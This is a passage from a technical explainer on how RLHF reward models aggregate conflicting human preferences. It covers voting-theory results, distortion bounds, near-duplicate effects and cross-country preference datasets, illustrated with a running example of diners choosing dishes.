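Developers can also ask several people about each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this, treating the minority's answers as noise. If the panels are large enough to identify the true majority every time, each p_ij in the proof becomes either 1 or 0. The theorem still applies, but an item's Borda score is now the fraction of the other items it beats in a majority vote. Ranking items by this fraction is known as the Copeland rule.

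In the four-dish example, H wins three contests, M two, D one and L none. H now comes first whether or not the judges see D. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, with majority labels, the fit gives the top score to any response that a majority prefers to each alternative. Voting theorists call such a response the Condorcet winner.

The drawback is that the new order, H, M, D, L, is exactly the ranking of the 55%, and the other 45% have no influence on it. The original labels put L, the favourite of the 45%, above the dull dish, D, but the new order reverses them.

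Majority labels also don't record how divided people were, because a 55% majority produces the same label as a unanimous vote. When every label for a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so there is no best finite gap. A penalty on large scores keeps the gap finite, but the size of the gap then depends more on the penalty and other technical choices than on the size of the majority.

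In the two-group example, majority labels would always favour the high-overlap dish if group B supplied less than half of the judges, and the other dish if it supplied more than half. With raw labels, the gap between the dishes' scores shrinks steadily towards zero as the groups approach equal size. A small change in recruitment would therefore have little effect on the scores with raw labels, but near the halfway point it could reverse them completely with majority labels.

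A majority vote doesn't always give a consistent order. In a classic example that Xiao and colleagues repeat, a third of people rank three options 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds of people then prefer option 1 to option 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. Each option wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get the same score, whether the model is fitted to majority labels or raw ones. The model then gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, although two-thirds of people agree on every pair.

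Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary reward models have much the same advantage as those trained on majority labels, because usually at most one person judges each comparison, so the recorded preference is already 1 or 0. They offer this to explain why the standard method works well in practice. The mathematics is correct, but the winner it guarantees is the response that beats all the others in the recorded labels, and one person's label may differ from the majority's preference. In the four-dish example, if a different random person judged each pair, H would win all three of its comparisons only 17% of the time (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55).

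A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose the training data contain thousands of prompts like this one, each with its own versions of the four dishes, and the network learns to recognise the four types. With one judge per pair, about 55% of the labels will favour an H dish over an M dish. This is the original split, so the network will again score M highest. With five judges per pair, the majority will favour H over M for about 59% of the prompts, and M will still score highest. H will score higher than M only when its share of these majority labels passes two-thirds, which takes at least 19 judges per pair.

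## What a single score loses even with unlimited data

Unlimited judgments would remove the errors that come from a small sample, but a choice between two dishes would still leave out information such as how much the person cares. Other losses come from which dishes are compared, the limits on the scores a reward model can express, and the strength of the training that follows.

### How much people care

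Suppose 60% of diners prefer gratin to beef by 1 unit of enjoyment, and 40% prefer beef by 3 units. If everyone always picks the dish they prefer, gratin wins 60% of the judgments and its fitted score is 0.41 higher. But switching everyone from gratin to beef would raise average enjoyment by 0.6 units, because 40% of diners would gain 3 units each and 60% would lose 1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This makes its answers slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

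More answers of the same kind can't reveal the problem. If the 60% preferred the gratin by 3 units and the 40% preferred the beef by 1, the votes would still split 60 to 40, but the gratin would now be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed method that learns from unlimited anonymous comparisons, there is some population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly. (Utility is the economists' word for how much someone values an outcome.)

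The fit can go wrong even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair. In the earlier example with dishes H, M, D and L, suppose the 55% value them at 10, 5, 4 and 0, and the 45% value them at 0, 2, 1 and 3. The averages are 5.5, 3.65, 2.65 and 1.35. H has the highest average and beats every other dish in a majority vote, but the fit puts M first because M has the highest Borda score.

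Random errors can help, because people make fewer of them when they care more. Suppose each diner in the first example follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with a personal gap of 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority. The majority then choose the gratin 73% of the time, and the minority choose the beef 95% of the time. The beef wins 54% of the pooled judgments and rightly gets the higher score. But if the gaps are 3 and 9, both groups nearly always choose their favourite, and the gratin wins again with 57%.

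Errors also reveal little about the size of very strong preferences. If two diners each answer half the questions and the gratin wins 60% of the time, both might prefer it by 0.41, or one might prefer it by 20 and the other might prefer the beef by 1.39. The pooled data are identical, but the average preference for the gratin is 0.41 in the first case and 9.3 in the second. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with two people and two options, no method can put a limit on the error in the estimated average.

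Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit ranks items correctly by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across items and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each item. These conditions might describe careless tasting, but they describe cultural differences poorly, because someone who likes one dish more than average will probably also like similar dishes more than average, and some dishes divide people more than others.

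Whether intensity should count is a separate question. Adding up people's enjoyment requires a common unit, and there is no agreed way to measure one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer might reasonably prefer to give everyone an equal vote when the question is what to suggest for dinner, but not when it is whether to mention the Pell Grant.

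### When a second comparison helps

An average doesn't show how evenly a benefit is spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality might prefer the first. They could, for instance, multiply people's utilities instead of adding them, which favors the first response because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

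This is the earlier problem of telling noise from different tastes. If each person makes only one comparison, an evenly divided population and an indifferent one both split their answers equally between the two responses, so no method could use those answers to decide whether the first response is fairer.

A second comparison from each person can distinguish these populations if it depends on the same taste as the first. Suppose each person makes two choices, each between a dish with high flavour overlap and one with low overlap. Indifferent people will choose the same type both times 50% of the time. If half of the population chooses high overlap with probability 0.88 and the other half with probability 0.12, the two choices will match 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). High-overlap dishes still win half of the comparisons in both populations, so the populations differ only in how often a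 person's two choices match.

This works because the example assumes that one taste governs both choices. If someone's choice between two desserts had nothing to do with their choice between two stews, the second answer would not help. Halpern and colleagues study models in which a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. They report that, under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of types of people. Developers could then optimise for the average, for equality or for some other goal.

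The earlier check, repeating the same question, requires fewer assumptions about taste, but it only works if the first answer doesn't influence the second. An indifferent diner who picks the gratin at random, then remembers that choice and repeats it to seem consistent, will appear to have a firm preference.

The usual fit would not benefit from these extra answers, because it adds up the loss from each comparison separately and ignores which ones came from the same person. Developers would have to record which answers came from the same person and use a method that takes this into account. Halpern and colleagues mention that developers could also ask people to pick the best of three responses, and measure how long people take to decide, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

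*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that even minimal information about users can improve the result substantially, and that full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best policy. But for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, it also finds a conflict between eventually reaching the right answer and needing only a reasonable amount of data.

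### How much average benefit a method can lose

Distortion measures how much worse off people can be because of the missing information. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy a method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average utility they could have had.

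Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose according to

P(y preferred to z) = σ(η × (u(y) − u(z)))

Here u(y) is the person's own utility for y, σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, and η measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

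(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

however many people take part. For Bradley–Terry reward learning, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number when training can move the policy as far as it likes. The true value lies somewhere between the two, and for large η it is at least about η, or twice the bound for any method. A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves the lower bound exactly.

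| η | Chance of choosing a worthless dish over a perfect one | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues consider a 1% error rate plausible and call 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case. The bounds rise as people become more reliable, because reliable answers contain less information about intensity.

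The lower bound comes from a population in which every comparison splits evenly. In an example with η = 4.6 and a long menu, about 19% of diners value a bitter melon soup at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81% value the soup at 0 and every other dish at 0.1. When the soup is compared with another dish, the minority nearly always choose it and the majority choose it 39% of the time, so it wins 50% of the time overall. Everyone is indifferent between the other dishes, so those comparisons also split evenly. No method can identify the soup as different from these comparisons, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of every other dish is 0.08, a ratio of 2.3.

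The coin tosses balance because the Bradley–Terry choice probability flattens out as preferences get stronger. A diner who values the soup by 1 unit more than the alternative chooses it 49 percentage points more often than chance. A diner with a preference of 0.1 units chooses the preferred dish 11 points more often than chance. The first diner cares ten times as much but has only about four times the influence.

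Losses can be much larger when developers limit how far the trained policy can move from the original one, as they usually do. Suppose 96% of diners value noodles at 1, salad at 0.22 and liver at 0, while 4% value liver at 1 and the other two at 0. Salad's average utility is 0.21, about five times liver's 0.04. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons in the data involve noodles. With η at 4.6, liver beats noodles 4.9% of the time and salad beats noodles 4.6% of the time, so the fitted score ranks liver above salad, although salad would win 70% of direct comparisons between the two. If the original policy almost never suggests noodles, and the limit keeps it from suggesting them much more often, training will make it suggest liver.

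Gölz and colleagues use an example like this to show that the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with η. The distortion has no upper limit if developers choose the two items in a pair in a correlated way. However, the example depends on noodles being common in the comparisons and rare in the system's suggestions. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They study a version of reward learning that caps extreme scores. Without a mismatch, its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, the distortion typically grows roughly in proportion to η and to the logarithm of the mismatch, so a thousandfold mismatch counts as about 7. They conclude that the method does not usually break down just because users disagree. Developers who collect comparisons of their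 own system's responses should have a small mismatch, but those who reuse comparisons of another system's responses may not.

These bounds are all worst cases, and they depend on where the utility scale starts. If every dish on the menu had a utility of at least 0.5 for everyone, the distortion could not exceed 2.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found much smaller losses in an experiment with real tastes. They took ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from the Great American Coffee Taste Test and converted them into one simulated comparison per person. They then trained policies on the comparisons and used other people's ratings to measure the benefit. They calculated distortion for everyone together and for five overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children, comparing each group's average with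 the best that a single fixed policy could do for that group.

When people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28 under a shared policy based on maximal lotteries, so it got about 78% of the benefit available to it. A policy that took people's groups into account reduced the distortion to 1.08. The theoretical bound in this case is infinite. With η at 4, the shared policy's distortion was 1.27, while the worst-case bound for a whole population is 2.07.

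Training on pooled comparisons raised the average for the whole population but still lowered it for several groups. The shared policy's worst-group distortion was 1.28, which is worse than the 1.12 from choosing among the four coffees at random. The study doesn't show how large the loss would be between cultures, because the groups came from a single American tasting, and people probably disagree less about four coffees than they would about four cuisines. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, and they did not test Bradley–Terry reward learning.

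### Many versions of one answer

Suppose 70% of people rank three dishes in the order stew, gratin, salad, and 30% rank them gratin, salad, stew. The stew has a Borda score of 0.70, the gratin 0.65 and the salad 0.15. Now add a second salad that differs only in its garnish, so that people choose between the two salads at random. The stew's score is still 0.70, but the gratin's rises to 0.77 because it beats both salads every time. The gratin now has the highest score, although nobody has changed how they rank the original three dishes.

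The dull dish D changed the winner in a similar way, but near-duplicates are more common in chatbot data. Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words, so how many versions of an answer a dataset contains depends largely on how the developers generated and filtered the responses. Near-duplicate ingredients, such as two kinds of pepper, also inflated the apparent support for the food pairing hypothesis.

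Procaccia and colleagues prove that the usual fit is sensitive to near-duplicates and propose a correction. They place every response in a space where similar responses are close together, and weight each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses.

In one example from Procaccia and colleagues, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third leaves the first two weights almost unchanged, at 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and fourth responses share the remaining 0.42. In the salad example, the two salads would each count about half as much, and the stew would win again. They prove that under this method, adding a copy changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close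 enough to the original.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a test with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played the part of three types of judges, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the usual fit, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but descriptions about art scored highest after they added near-duplicates. The weighted fit gave almost the same scores both times. The researchers designed the test to show the problem, and they say it does not indicate how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

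The correction also requires someone to decide which responses count as similar. The proof assumes that nobody's opinion changes much between similar responses. Two recipes for the same stew, one with beef and one with pork, might be nearly identical as text, but the difference is decisive for a diner who does not eat pork. If the weighting treats them as versions of one dish, it could hide that difference.

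### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

A good aggregate score should at least respect unanimity. If everyone prefers one dish to another, the preferred dish should have the higher score.

The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies this condition when each dish can take any score. Suppose everyone prefers an omelette with chives to a plain one. Anyone with a consistent ranking then also prefers the omelette with chives to every dish they rank below the plain one. The omelette with chives therefore has a higher Borda score, and so a higher fitted score.

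Real reward models calculate scores from features of the response, so the scores of different responses are not independent. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that this dependence can violate unanimity. The proof covers scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features, for a broad family of loss functions that includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

A reward model with only one feature, the shared-compound score N_s, is enough to show how this happens. It scores a dish as θ × N_s, and training can change only θ. Half of the comparisons are between the omelette with chives (N_s = 11) and the plain one (N_s = 10), and everyone prefers the one with chives. The other half are between a dish with an N_s of 20 and one with an N_s of 10, and 80% of people prefer the one with 10.

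The loss is lowest when θ is about −0.108. The model then predicts that 75% of people will prefer the second dish in the other pair, which is close to the true 80%. But it predicts that only 47% will prefer the omelette with chives, when everyone does.

The fitted score goes against the unanimous preference because the two omelettes differ by only one compound. A slightly negative θ barely changes their predicted probabilities, but it greatly improves the prediction for the pair that differs by ten. The fit minimises total loss and gives no priority to unanimous preferences. If each dish had its own score, fitting one pair would not affect the other.

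Adding a feature for chives would fix this example, but Ge and colleagues show that for each loss function in the family, some combination of features, responses and judges causes a reversal. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later extended this result to richer kinds of reward model. Neither result shows that reversals are common. Developers often train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom than Ge and colleagues' proof allows, and perfect unanimity is rare. But the same mechanism could weaken a preference that people in all cultures share if the features that express it also vary with something the majority dislikes.

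### How training enlarges a gap

Even an accurate score can produce a one-sided system. In the ideal case described earlier, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(β × the gap between their scores), where β is the strength of training. In the example where group A supplied 94.3% of the judgments, the high-overlap dish scored 1.64 higher than the low-overlap dish. Training therefore multiplies the odds of suggesting the high-overlap dish over the other by about 5 when β is 1 and about 137 when β is 3.

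If the system starts out equally likely to suggest either dish, training with a β of 1 makes it suggest the low-overlap dish 16% of the time, which equals that dish's share of the pooled judgments. With a β of 3, it suggests the dish only 0.7% of the time. The judgments are the same in both cases, so this drop in suggestions of group B's usual favourite comes entirely from the training.

This does not necessarily reduce average benefit. If everyone cares equally about getting their favourite, always suggesting the high-overlap dish gives the highest average, because group A is so much larger. Group B would have to care more than 16 times as much to change that. But strong training removes variety, along with group B's chance of sometimes getting what it wants. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse".

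Training also magnifies the other errors. In the four-dish example, M's fitted score is 0.37 above H's, although 55% of people prefer H. If β is 3 and M and H start out equally likely, the trained system will suggest M about three times as often as H. A near-duplicate that reverses a small gap between two scores can also change which response dominates.

The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it found the optimum. Real training stops earlier and adjusts one network for all prompts at once, so the odds for a given pair may change by more or less than the formula predicts. The result also depends on the original policy. If the system began by suggesting the low-overlap dish nine times as often as the other, it would still suggest it 64% of the time with β at 1, but only 6% of the time with β at 3.

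## What has been measured in preference data and reward models

Groups A and B had opposite tastes by assumption. Real judgments of AI responses seem to differ less between countries, at least in the few studies that allow a comparison, and people within each country disagree a great deal. Reward models predict some countries' judgments better than others', but the tests are small, and none shows whether a reward model follows the largest group of judges.

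### Who judged and what they compared

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people who talked to 21 chatbots in late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four chatbots, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued the conversation with the chatbot they had rated highest. The researchers asked each person to have two conversations about their values, two about something controversial, and two about anything they liked. Recipes and travel were more common topics in the last two. The chatbots are long out of date, but researchers still use the ratings to test reward models.

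*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four responses, mostly in languages other than English. The paper also reports a survey, run through the polling company YouGov, in which 15,000 people in the same countries chose between responses the researchers had prepared in advance.

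Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built the third dataset, *PLURAL*, from the Integrated Values Survey, which asked people in 92 countries about matters such as family, work and religion. They sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. Language models then turned each person's answers into invented requests for advice. Each request came with one response that fitted the person's answers and another that went against them, but nobody compared the two.

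| Data | People | Countries | Sampling | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | Online workers, matched to the census in the UK and US only | Ratings of live responses, in English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | Paid annotators, with a subset of 2,215 balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | Choices among four responses, 66% of them not in English |
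| YouGov survey | 15,000 | 5 | Nationally representative | Choices among four prepared responses |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 | Nationally representative by sex, age and education | Pairs written by language models from survey answers |

PRISM and Community Alignment record real judgments, but their samples are unrepresentative. Agarwal and colleagues point out that all of PRISM's participants spoke English and over 40% came from the UK and US. Community Alignment's annotators also needed some English to read the instructions. About 82% of its Indian annotators had completed higher education, and 69% were men. Educated people who work online in English may differ less from country to country than the general population does, so both datasets could understate cultural differences.

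PLURAL's respondents represent their countries better, but its preferences are guesses. Someone who told an interviewer that family matters more than leisure might still prefer a chatbot's defence of leisure because it was clearer or kinder. PLURAL is therefore evidence about people's values, but it can't show which responses they would choose.

### How much countries differ

The YouGov survey is the best source for comparing countries, because it combines representative samples with real choices between the same responses. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and showed each participant 20 of them. Each prompt had four responses, all written by Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. One was the model's default answer, and the other three were written with instructions to reflect different values. Professionals translated nearly all the prompts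 and responses into the other languages.

Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in surveys of values around the world. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Countries differ considerably on both when interviewers ask about God or abortion. But Zhang and colleagues found that the dimensions did not explain why people in different countries chose different chatbot responses. They suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than politics.

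That result excludes every case where someone chose the default answer, and the countries did differ in how often this happened. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Choosing at random among the four responses would give 25%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a person's country matters. Write p_c for the fraction of choices that went to the default in country c, and p for the average over the five countries, which is 0.49. Then

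share explained by country = variance of p_c / (p × (1 − p)) = 0.0075 / 0.25 = 3%

The numerator measures how far the countries are from their average, and the denominator is the total variance of a choice that goes one way 49% of the time. The resulting share of 3% is close to the share that culture explained in the odour rankings. The other 97% comes from differences between prompts, differences between people in the same country, and noise.

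Here too, the countries differ more in how strongly they prefer the default than in whether they prefer it. Even in India, the default was more popular than the average alternative, since the other three responses shared the remaining 65%. But all of these figures are averages over many prompts. If Indians strongly preferred the default on some prompts and strongly rejected it on others, averaging would hide this, and the true effect of country would be larger than 3%.

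The cause of the gap between the US and India is also unclear. Half of the Indian participants read the responses in Hindi, and translation may have removed some of the style that Americans liked in the default. Careless answers would pull the share of Indians choosing the default towards 25%, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If attentive Indians chose the default as often as Americans did, 72% of Indian answers would have to be random to bring that share down to 35%.

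Among PRISM's participants, chatbot rankings also differed by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. These differences are weak evidence of different tastes. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 participants gave noisy results, with the top ten chatbots scoring similarly. Participants also asked their own questions, so a chatbot could do well in one region because it was good at the topics people raised there.

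Sliders have the same problem as the scales in the odour studies, because people in some places may simply use the upper end more. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) had listeners in Italy, Japan and elsewhere rate music on qualities such as taste, emotion and temperature. The Japanese listeners gave higher ratings overall, so the researchers also analysed each rating relative to the same person's other ratings. Patterns of high and low ratings across qualities remained after this correction. The problem mostly disappears if researchers use PRISM's ratings only to find which of two replies a person rated higher, as they do when they train reward models.

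None of these studies reports how often most people in one country prefer a response that most people in another country reject. That number would show whether real countries resemble groups A and B. Researchers should be able to calculate it from the YouGov survey, which collected about 1,000 answers per prompt in each country, by counting how often two countries rank a pair of responses to the same prompt in opposite orders.

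*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a smaller study, tested KidLlama, a chatbot for children that its developers trained with separate rules for each country. Three judges from each of four countries compared its responses with those of a general-purpose model, on 50 examples per country. Judges in all four countries preferred KidLlama, and those in Pakistan chose it 69% of the time. This doesn't show that the countries agree, because with separate rules for each country, judges could all prefer KidLlama while wanting different things from it.

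### How much people disagree within a country

Zhang and colleagues report that people within each country vary widely on the two value dimensions. They scored each choice as 1 for a secular or self-expression response, 0.5 for a balanced response and 0 for a traditional or survival response, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but many scored well above or below it.

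Some of this spread must be noise. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these dimensions, or seven per dimension if evenly divided. Americans chose the default on most prompts, and the analysis leaves those prompts out, so an average American's score on one dimension is based on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of a country of such people would also cluster around the middle, with many well to either side. Researchers would need to ask the same people similar questions again to learn how much of the variation is stable.

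PRISM gives other signs that individuals disagree. Kirk and colleagues compared people who had asked almost the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had all asked whether God exists. People still differed in which replies they preferred, so the choice of topic can't account for all the disagreement. The researchers also calculated how often Americans would choose the chatbot most popular among Americans if they saw its reply beside those of three others. They would choose it 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and prefer one of the others more than half the time.

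Indonesians can disagree even in very small panels. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 2026) uses 366 questions about moral dilemmas, each with four possible answers and the votes of five citizens. On 72 of the questions, two answers tied for the most votes. The paper's language model predicted Indonesian answers with 69% accuracy when trained on all five votes, and 65% when trained only on the majority's choice. This suggests that the minority votes carry information, although keeping all the votes also gave the model five times as many training examples.

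PLURAL appears to show much larger differences between countries. Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% using the responses that language models wrote for PLURAL, compared with 20% for random guessing. The 78% may be slightly inflated, because the models knew each respondent's demographic details and may have added local details to the responses.

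But a program can identify someone's country easily even if country explains very little about any one answer. Suppose people in two countries answer 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and 60% of people in one country say yes to each question, compared with 40% in the other. Country explains only 4% of the variance in each answer. But if you guess a person's country from whether they said yes more than 25 times, you'll be right about 92% of the time, because the small differences add up. So the high accuracy for PLURAL is compatible with the small share that country explained in the YouGov survey.

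A reward model predicts one choice at a time, so if country explains 4% of the variation in individual choices, giving the model the judge's country will improve its predictions only slightly. A record of the judge's own earlier choices could help more, provided the disagreement within countries is stable.

None of these studies measures how much of the variation in judgments of AI responses comes from country, individual taste and noise. Arshamian and colleagues separated the effects of culture and individual taste for odours. Community Alignment could provide part of the answer for AI responses, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses and the typical annotator made 67 choices. Researchers could use these data to check whether the same people consistently disagree with their compatriots in the same way.

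### Responses that judges never see

People can only reveal a difference in taste if the responses they compare differ in the relevant way. If a cook serves Ana and Ben four versions of potato gratin, they may well agree on the best one, and the cook won't learn that Ben would rather have beef.

Zhang and colleagues gave the survey's prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the values in each response. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the responses leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and they covered the preferences of only 41% of the people in the survey. When a model produced four separate responses to the same prompt, which is how developers usually collect candidates, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time.

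A reward model trained on such data can't learn much about people who want traditional answers, however many of them the developers recruit, because the new judges would still be choosing between the same kinds of response. In the two-group example, by contrast, group B was outvoted, and developers could help it by collecting more of its judgments. For the same reason, agreement between countries in older datasets may partly reflect how similar the responses were.

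For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore asked one model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. With the same approach on the survey's prompts, the share of response sets that included a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share that included a survival response rose to 53%. However, the dataset may exaggerate disagreement, because people normally see a chatbot's usual answers and might disagree less about those than about four responses written to differ.

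### Reward-model accuracy by country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested two publicly available reward models on PRISM data from seven countries. Accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the person rated higher. Guessing would give 50%. The paper does not report the number of comparisons in the table below, but it follows from the published percentages.

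| Country | Comparisons | OpenAssistant accuracy | Tülu 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 346 | 60% | 69% |
| Australia | 411 | 60% | 66% |
| Chile | 462 | 55% | 64% |
| South Africa | 281 | 64% | 63% |
| Israel | 284 | 63% | 63% |
| New Zealand | 359 | 57% | 62% |
| Mexico | 122 | 52% | 52% |

Both reward models did little better than guessing on the comparisons from Mexico. But with 122 comparisons, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The typical PRISM participant rated 19 sets of replies, so these comparisons probably come from no more than about six people. A few people who had unusual tastes or used the slider carelessly could produce this result.

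The differences among all seven countries are borderline statistically significant. If every comparison were independent, a chi-squared test would give about 12.6 for OpenAssistant and 13.5 for Tülu 3, against a conventional threshold of 12.6. Comparisons by the same person are not independent, so the actual evidence is weaker.

The ranking of countries by accuracy doesn't suggest a simple Western bias. OpenAssistant was most accurate for South Africa and Israel, and less accurate for New Zealand than for Canada or Australia. Tülu 3 was most accurate for Canada and Australia, which fits such a bias better, but it was slightly less accurate for New Zealand than for Chile.

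Low accuracy for a country may reflect inconsistent judgments as well as a missed national taste. In the two-group example, people were inconsistent enough that a perfect model could match only 88% of their judgments. Nobody has measured the equivalent limit for each country in PRISM, and it could be lower where participants saw more replies of similar quality. Further training on a country's own judgments would help if the reward models had missed a national taste, but it raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points for Tülu 3 and 3.6 for OpenAssistant. Even the larger gain may come partly from training on PRISM's type of conversation.

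The most important gap is that Oh and colleagues left out the US and UK because they regarded those countries as representing majority opinion. Without them, we can't tell whether the average accuracies of 59% and 63% are low. If both reward models also scored about 60% for Americans, the problem would be that people's choices are hard to predict, not that the models favour Americans.

### Scores in different languages

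Language can affect a reward model's scores apart from any influence of the judges. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared how consistently reward models score prompts in different languages, and found low consistency for most languages. One model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored most consistently on Chinese prompts, while two others leaned towards English.

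The researchers' explanation is that each reward model starts as a language model that was trained on more text in some languages than in others. They describe Qwen, the base model for Skywork, as trained mostly on Chinese, and Llama and Gemma, the base models for the other two, as trained mainly on English. Three models are too few to establish this explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, a reward model could favour English-speaking users because of the text it was trained on before anyone judged a response, and balancing the judges would not remove every bias.

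*CRISP* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that reward models which perform well in general may do worse in other languages or where preferences depend on culture. But a model may score Hindi responses badly simply because it is weak in Hindi, in which case more Hindi text would help more than separate scores for each culture.

### Whether reward models follow the largest group

An overall accuracy figure can't answer this question, because it can hide large errors about one group, as it did for group B. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that even a model that predicts the whole population's split exactly may swap the preferences of two equal-sized groups. Researchers therefore need separate results for each group. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a country is not a culture, and that smaller groups give less certain estimates, as the Mexican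 figure shows.

The closest real evidence comes from an experiment by Kirk and colleagues that didn't involve a reward model. They picked the chatbot that a sample of American participants rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited other people. When the sample came from only one group, people outside that group generally got a worse result. A sample of 100 white Americans tended to produce a better choice for the population as a whole than a representative sample of 100 did, but a worse one for everyone who wasn't white. The two-group arithmetic predicts this pattern, because the larger group's gains outweigh the smaller group's losses in the population average.

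Choosing one of 21 chatbots is much cruder than fitting a score to every response, though. The researchers also ran the experiment with British participants, but they always compared groups within a single country. Community Alignment would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train the same reward model several times, changing only the share of judgments from India, and measure its accuracy in all five countries each time. If the reward model follows the largest group, its accuracy should rise for India and fall in the other four countries as India's share grows.

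This comparison would have to use English prompts, so it could include only Indians and Americans. If the prompts were in five languages, the language would reveal roughly where the judge lives, and the reward model could learn a different taste for each language. The judge's country would no longer be hidden context, so one reward model could serve an Italian and a Brazilian differently without anyone having designed it to.

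## Methods that keep more than one set of preferences

A single learned objective gives everyone the same ranking of responses only if the score doesn't depend on who is asking. A reward model can score the same response differently for an Italian and a Brazilian and still be one network trained with one loss.

### One objective with several rankings

Write r(y, c) for the score of dish y in context c. The context could be the diner's country, a description of their tastes, or anything else that affects their judgment. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only a small change:

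P(y preferred to z in context c) = σ(r(y, c) − r(z, c))

The gratin can now score above the beef when c is Ana and below it when c is Ben. Developers can supply the context as text in front of the prompt, so the network can stay the same.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested how well reward models use text that describes the context. They had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the response about vitamins and history, while a student entering a business competition should prefer the one about sales. A reward model that ignores the context can get only half of the examples right. Training on such examples raised a model's accuracy on new ones from 75–87%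 to 96–99%.

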